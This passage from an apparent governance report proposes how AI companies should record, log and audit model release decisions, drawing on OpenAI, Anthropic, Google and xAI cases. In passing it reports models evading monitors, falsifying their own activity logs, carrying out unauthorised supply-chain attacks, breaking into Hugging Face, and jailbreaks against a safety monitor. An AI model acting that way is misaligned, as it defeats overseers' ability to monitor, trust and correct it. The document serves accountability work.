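| What conflicted? | The Model Spec's rule on sycophancy and users' apparent approval | Protection against weapons misuse, and legitimate use | Stopping attackers and helping defenders | Staying within authorisation and persistence |
| Which options did the company name? | Launch or withhold | ASL-2 or ASL-3, with ASL-4 ruled out | Release with advanced cyber functions limited | |
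| What lost? | Expert testers' unease | Some legitimate requests; some computing capacity | Some defensive work; speed; some ability to monitor | A more persistent model |
| Who objected inside the company? | Some expert testers, unnamed | | | |
| Which person decided? | | | | |
| What would reopen the decision? | | A finding that the model is below the threshold | | |
| When did the reasons appear? | A week after launch | At launch | From 7 August to launch day | With the announcement |

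The row for the person who decided contains no names, as all four explanations use "we" or the company's name. Readers can guess who decided from the companies' own rules. For example, the policy in force in May 2025 assigned such decisions to Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. But the rules don't show whether the right people signed, or whether they did so before the launch.

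The row on reopening is nearly as empty. GPT-6.1's entry is blank because "more time to meet our safety standards" is an aim with no test for whether it has been met. These two rows would be among the safest to fill, because an approver's name and the date of the next review would not help someone build a weapon or attack a network.

### Tracing a claim through a system card

OpenAI referred readers of its Astra posts to the system card for details. To trace a claim in such a card to a decision, a reader needs to know which test supports the claim, what result would have been acceptable, and how the claim affected the decision. OpenAI published Astra's 91.5% refusal rate and a comparison with the older model, then concluded from its safeguard work as a whole that the risk was low enough. Readers of the posts can't tell whether 85% would also have been acceptable, or whether a lower score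 would only have led to tighter access.

No study cited here measures how often readers of system cards can complete this kind of trace. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts safety claims into five main types and describes the material needed to evaluate each type and what developers typically leave out. It finds that reproducibility failures are concentrated among the most consequential claims. Its proposed standards would cover claims that justify a release, but NeurIPS is a research conference and can impose them only on papers submitted to it, so a developer could still make the same claim in a system card without meeting them.

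*The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise when someone is testing them, suggests a registry of system card claims. Each claim would have its own identifier, linked to the property tested, the scoring method, the test conditions and the available evidence. Readers could then trace a claim to its test much more easily. The registry would need one more field, listing the release decisions that relied on each claim, for readers to trace a claim to a decision.

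Astra shows how useful that field could be. OpenAI claimed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Both findings may be correct, since the tests differed. But somebody at OpenAI had to work out which decisions had relied on the more favourable claim, and a registry could have listed them immediately.

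A complete trail of evidence doesn't prove that the person who signed off understood it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), by researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London, argues that system cards and safety cases may no longer show that decision-makers understand the evidence, because developers work under time pressure and can now have AI write the documents. The researchers would require a description of what decision-makers need to understand about the decision, its framing, the safety justification, and the system in its context. Someone would also have to justify why that understanding was adequate.

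The researchers tried the method on a scenario in which a robotics company deploys a coding agent that might secretly pursue its own goals, and on the argument of a book about extinction from AI. Neither was a real release by a frontier developer, and the researchers call the method provisional. A version that takes less work would be to ask the signer to write the strongest objection and its answer in her own words. For Astra, she would have had to explain why worse monitoring was acceptable, which is hard to do convincingly after reading only a summary.

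System cards also change after the release decision. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated change log in the card for GPT-6 Astra. On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", a set of always-on agents powered by the model. Readers can see from the date that the appendix wasn't in the card at the launch on 3 September. An agent that runs all day is a different deployment from a chat assistant and has different opportunities to do harm, so it needs its own release decision even though the model is the same.

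### What the companies may hold internally

A company's failure to publish an answer is weak evidence that nobody wrote one down. If OpenAI followed the approval chain in its framework, the internal file on Astra should contain the Safety Advisory Group's reasons and a description of the residual risk, though perhaps nothing from the chief executive. Anthropic's policy provided for an internal Capability Report on Claude Opus 4 with much more detail than the announcement.

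The other two files are harder to predict. OpenAI presented the GPT-4o update as fairly subtle and didn't proactively announce it, so the testers' comments may have been in chat messages or in somebody's memory. GPT-6.1 had presumably been through many tests by September, but the advisory group may not have reviewed the results.

Some omissions are also justified. Anthropic had good reason not to publish the weapon scenarios that worried it most, and OpenAI shouldn't explain exactly how Astra evaded its monitors. But the same reasoning doesn't justify omitting that a company considered a delay or that three people objected to a launch.

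A customer or journalist who assesses a release should therefore write "not published" next to an unanswered question rather than conclude that the company never considered it. They should then ask the company whether a written answer exists, who holds it and when they wrote it. The company can reply without revealing hazardous details, and if it claims to have a record, an auditor can later ask to see it.

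## Checking a record afterwards

A company that produces a decision record a year after a release has to show that the text is what the deciders signed, because a record edited afterwards may well look better than an honest one. The reader then has to judge whether the decision was reasonable when it was made, and whether anyone carried out the commitments in the record.

### A log that nobody can quietly edit

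The person who keeps the decision log shouldn't work for the team whose releases are in it. In the invented company, the company secretary could do it, since she already holds the objectors' names. Each record gets the next number in sequence and a time from a clock that its writer can't set. Nobody deletes anything. To correct or update a record, someone adds a signed and dated amendment and leaves the old text readable:

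> Amendment 1 to record 17, 26 March, 10:40. In the test of 24 March, 30 days of messages revealed 60 of the 100 staged misuse attempts, and seven days revealed 56, or 93% as many. We will change to seven-day storage on 31 March. Signed: [name], chief executive.

A cryptographic hash makes secret edits detectable. This is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if someone alters a single comma. The company calculates each record's fingerprint from its text and the previous fingerprint:

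*h*ₙ = H(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If somebody rewrites record 17, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should send the latest one to its outside auditor every week. The auditor can keep it without reading the records.

This method shows only that the text hasn't changed since the deposit. A false reason recorded promptly would still have a matching fingerprint, and the method can't detect decisions that nobody recorded.

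Links to evidence should lead to a frozen copy, because the tested system keeps changing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model, describes attacks by outside testers on a monitor that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. The testers worked with earlier models, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration several times during the tests. It also updated the policy on which content counted as high-risk. A link to the current monitor would show a later reader a different version from the ones tested.

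Rosenbacke and colleagues say that OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 falsified their own activity logs. They recommend having the system that monitors an agent write the log, never the agent itself.

### Who can read the log

Board members should be able to open the log without asking the chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI board members who doubted the chief executive, Sam Altman, had to gather their evidence in secret. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, and his colleagues compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, some of them photographed with a phone. He sent the memos as disappearing messages, according to a New Yorker investigation shared on Readwise. They alleged that Altman had deceived executives and directors about safety procedures, among other things. Evidence collected this way is selective, and directors could have checked the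 allegations against a proper log if they had had access to one.

Auditors need the full log, the underlying evidence and a complete list of launches. Regulators need at least what the law entitles them to, in its original form. The public can have a summary. Besides the owner's name, Rosenbacke and colleagues would include whether anyone challenged the decision and what happened afterwards, and would require a reason and a time limit for anything left out. The invented company might publish this:

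> Record 17. [Name], chief executive, approved a restricted release with 30 days of message storage on 27 February. A staff member had challenged the storage period. We reduced it to seven days on 31 March, after a test. We are withholding the list of blocked tasks until 1 March next year because it would help people evade the filters.

### The reviewer's procedure

The reviewer should choose which decisions to examine, and should choose them from the list of launches, since a release without a record won't appear in the log. Suppose the invented company made 40 release decisions last year and four of the records have serious faults. If the reviewer reads 10 at random, the chance of missing all four is

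(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37),

or about 30%. Reading 20 reduces it to about 5%. A practical compromise is to read every record for the riskiest releases and a random sample of the others.

Next, the reviewer compares the times in the log with those in sources the release team doesn't control, such as calendar invitations and the system that puts models online. If the meeting ended at 11:00, the model went live at 14:00 and the rationale dates from the following Tuesday, someone has to explain why it was written after the release.

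The reviewer should then pick one important claim and trace it back to its evidence. For example, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Anyone who had asked to see the three approvals would quickly have found that two were missing.

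An interview with an objector can reveal what the documents don't. The reviewer should ask her whether the entry describes her objection fairly, whether she received the answer before the signature, and how her managers treated her afterwards. People who have left may speak more freely, although some will have a grievance. In October 2026, three former safety researchers accused OpenAI of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and blamed a breach of trust. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the researchers' claim that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Current staff may be afraid whichever side is right, so a reviewer shouldn't take their silence as agreement.

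Finally, the reviewer checks the revisit conditions against the raw figures. The invented company promised to reconvene the deciders if its monitors confirmed more than 14 misuse incidents in any two consecutive weeks. Suppose the weekly counts were 4, 8, 8 and 4. A team that reported in fixed two-week periods would see 12 and 12 and do nothing, but the middle two weeks total 16. If the company has no count for some weeks, the reviewer should record the condition as unmonitored, since nobody can know whether incidents exceeded the limit.

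Looser promises need the same check. Outside testers found six complete universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many forbidden requests) against the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI promised to fix them but decided they shouldn't block the launch, partly because it had other safeguards. The system card gives no deadline for the fixes and names no one responsible for them. A reviewer could ask six months later how many of the six jailbreaks still worked.

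### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even though the result depended partly on luck or on facts nobody could have known. In the invented case, there was about a 23% chance that misuse would be high enough to make the six-week delay the better option. The restricted release could therefore be the right choice and still turn out worse than the delay. A company that made ten independent decisions, each with the same 23% risk, would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.77^10) of at least one turning out worse than the alternative.

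Because of this bias, reckless decisions that happen to turn out well also go unexamined, since hardly anyone investigates a successful launch. This is another reason to choose records at random. For ordinary releases, the company can give the reviewer the record up to the signature and ask for a judgment before revealing what happened. This won't work for a widely reported disaster, because the reviewer will already know the outcome.

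Results still matter when the reviewer looks at many decisions together. If harmful events that the company considered 10% likely happen 40% of the time, its estimates are too optimistic, even if each one looked reasonable.

Judging people only on what they knew can reward them for not finding out, so the reviewer should also consider what the deciders could have learned with reasonable effort. The July incident at OpenAI shows why this can be difficult. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that engineers had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Someone reviewing a decision from June would need to establish what the engineers had seen, whether they had told the deciders, and whether it would have been reasonable to investigate sooner.

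### Signs of a bad record

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so it should lead to a question before it leads to a finding.

| Failure | Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons written after the event | The rationale cites a result that didn't exist on the signing date | Someone added a later result without marking it as an amendment |
| Identical wording across releases | Only the model's name has changed | The risks and safeguards really are the same |
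| Only one real option | The others have no owner, date or cost | A law ruled out the rest |
| Objections without answers | The next entry after the objection is the signature | The answer is in a linked memorandum |
| Missing approvals | The launch list contains a release that nobody signed | A delegate signed in another system |
| Conditions nobody monitors | The responsible person has left, or the measurements stop | A successor tracks them elsewhere |

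The easiest way to judge copied wording is to look for a fact that is true only of this release. Copied evidence is more serious. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a February 2026 update to Google's Deep Think reasoning mode. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety evaluations applied. Google later said it had also carried out additional evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If the record gave the exact model version, a reader could check this immediately.

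A threshold whose scope changes after the test is another warning sign. According to Gallagher, xAI's safety framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular benchmark. A week after publishing the framework, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. If xAI had decided this before it saw the score, a dated entry saying so would have helped its case considerably.

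### GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board

In May 2026, a federal court in California heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati said Sam Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff…* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". The New Yorker had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* adds that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who then headed the legal department, and found that his account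 differed from Altman's.

Murati was under oath, but she was describing a conversation from years earlier and now runs a competing AI company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* noted that Musk could also benefit from hindering a competitor. But Murati publicly supported Altman's return after the board removed him in 2023, so hostility alone doesn't explain her testimony well. Her answer doesn't establish whether Altman invented the legal department's view or misunderstood something Kwon had said.

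A good record would have included a short entry on whether the model needed the board's approval, quoting the rule and Kwon's answer, with the date and the model version. Murati could have read it before the launch and the court afterwards. The lawyers' reasoning could have stayed in a privileged file. The entry would have shown what Kwon advised and whether the board reviewed the model, but not what Altman believed when he spoke to Murati.

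An approval or exemption should count only if whoever gave it enters it in the log. This rule would also have covered the three GPT-4 enhancements, because the safety committee would have had to enter each approval itself.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. The framework included misalignment safeguards for large-scale use of such a model inside the company, in case it deceived its developers or worked against them.

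The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so such a release could have broken the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company argued that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model hadn't shown this. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had explained the intended meaning in the system card.

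#### Was the wording ambiguous?

Independent evidence supports OpenAI on this point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, had already found it unclear whether the safeguards also depended on long-range autonomy. The commentary is highly critical of OpenAI, so it was hardly written to excuse the company. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents. According to Gallagher, whose article gives the Midas Project's side, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin.

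OpenAI wrote in February that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, although a reader had pointed this out when the framework was new. The Midas Project argued that, even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

#### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and, according to Nolan, on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The card's evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. OpenAI thought the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's set of multi-stage cyber scenarios.

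Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, warned that the model's greater ability to sabotage AI research might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. The company monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Its compliance therefore depended heavily on its narrower reading of the rule.

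#### What a record would have settled

The most useful entry would have shown when OpenAI adopted that reading and who approved it. It would be hard to accuse the company of inventing an excuse if the Safety Advisory Group had agreed on the reading months before anyone knew the model's cyber results, but the accusation would be much stronger if the reading first appeared after them. The record should also have included the scores on the substitute tests, the scores that would have counted as long-range autonomy, and any disagreement among the experts.

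OpenAI could instead have written a short misalignment report arguing that the model lacked autonomous capability. The 2025 commentary noted that the framework listed this among the arguments a company could use to show that a model was safe from misalignment. The report would have satisfied the stricter reading if the evidence was good enough. OpenAI could also have amended the framework before the launch.

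A court, not a record, would have to decide whether the law required the safeguards. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher is right to complain that no independent body can resolve such disputes before a model's release.

The dispute returned in July, after two other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly operating independently for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Treating the break-in as proof that the February decision was wrong would be outcome bias, especially since different models were involved. But OpenAI's reason for omitting the safeguards applied only to models without long-range autonomy.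 A revisit condition should therefore have required OpenAI to test each later model for long-range autonomy and to have the safeguards ready for the first one that showed it. Anyone reviewing the use of the July models should ask to see their test results.

### What to count

Counts can show whether a company uses its records, but every count becomes a target once people know that outsiders are watching it.

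| Count | What it may show | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after a challenge | Objections have an effect | Propose an extreme plan, then "concede" the intended one |
| Objections recorded | Staff speak up | Encourage trivial objections, or split one into five |
| Average time to answer an objection | Managers respond | Send a quick answer that doesn't address the point |
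| Releases stopped | Someone can say no | Count ordinary technical delays as safety stops |
| Revisit conditions handled on time | The company monitors its promises | Write conditions that will never occur |
| Time spent on independent checking | Reviewers have time to work | Declare the review complete while questions remain open |

Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative measure, because it includes objections that succeeded before anyone had to stop a release. They also note that many stops may mean either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on. The company should also publish the total number of challenges, since 12 changes out of 30 challenges is a much higher rate than 12 out of 300.

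The company can make the first trick in the table harder by counting a change only if the original plan was already in the locked first half of the record. The reviewer should also read a few of the changes, because some, such as moving a launch from Tuesday to Wednesday, show little about whether safety staff have any influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor keep the raw logs, check a sample of decisions and publish any change to the counting rules.

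### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent employee-level access to the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Whether this includes decision records depends on what employees are allowed to read. OpenAI's framework entitles staff only to a summary of the review, so an evaluator with the same rights might not see the full file, the objections or the chief executive's reasons. Anthropic's employees receive an unredacted roadmap, which would help an evaluator check promises but doesn't record individual releases.

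The agreements OpenAI signed with four outside firms in November were narrower, and the reported list of what the firms could see didn't include decision records. Apollo had four specific claims to test, so it would have little reason to examine why OpenAI released a particular model. Evaluators may still learn about a decision by interviewing the people involved, but they can't check those interviews against a record they haven't seen.

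Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that exceptions to an evaluator's access may grow until they cover the parts that matter. They also want evaluators to have independent funding and the power to stop certain actions. An evaluator can check a decision log without the power to stop a release, but needs to be able to report a refusal. The contract could include this:

> The evaluator may read any decision record, including its amendments, objections and linked evidence, within two working days of asking. The company may hide an objector's name. If it withholds anything else, the evaluator may publish the record's number and the company's reason.
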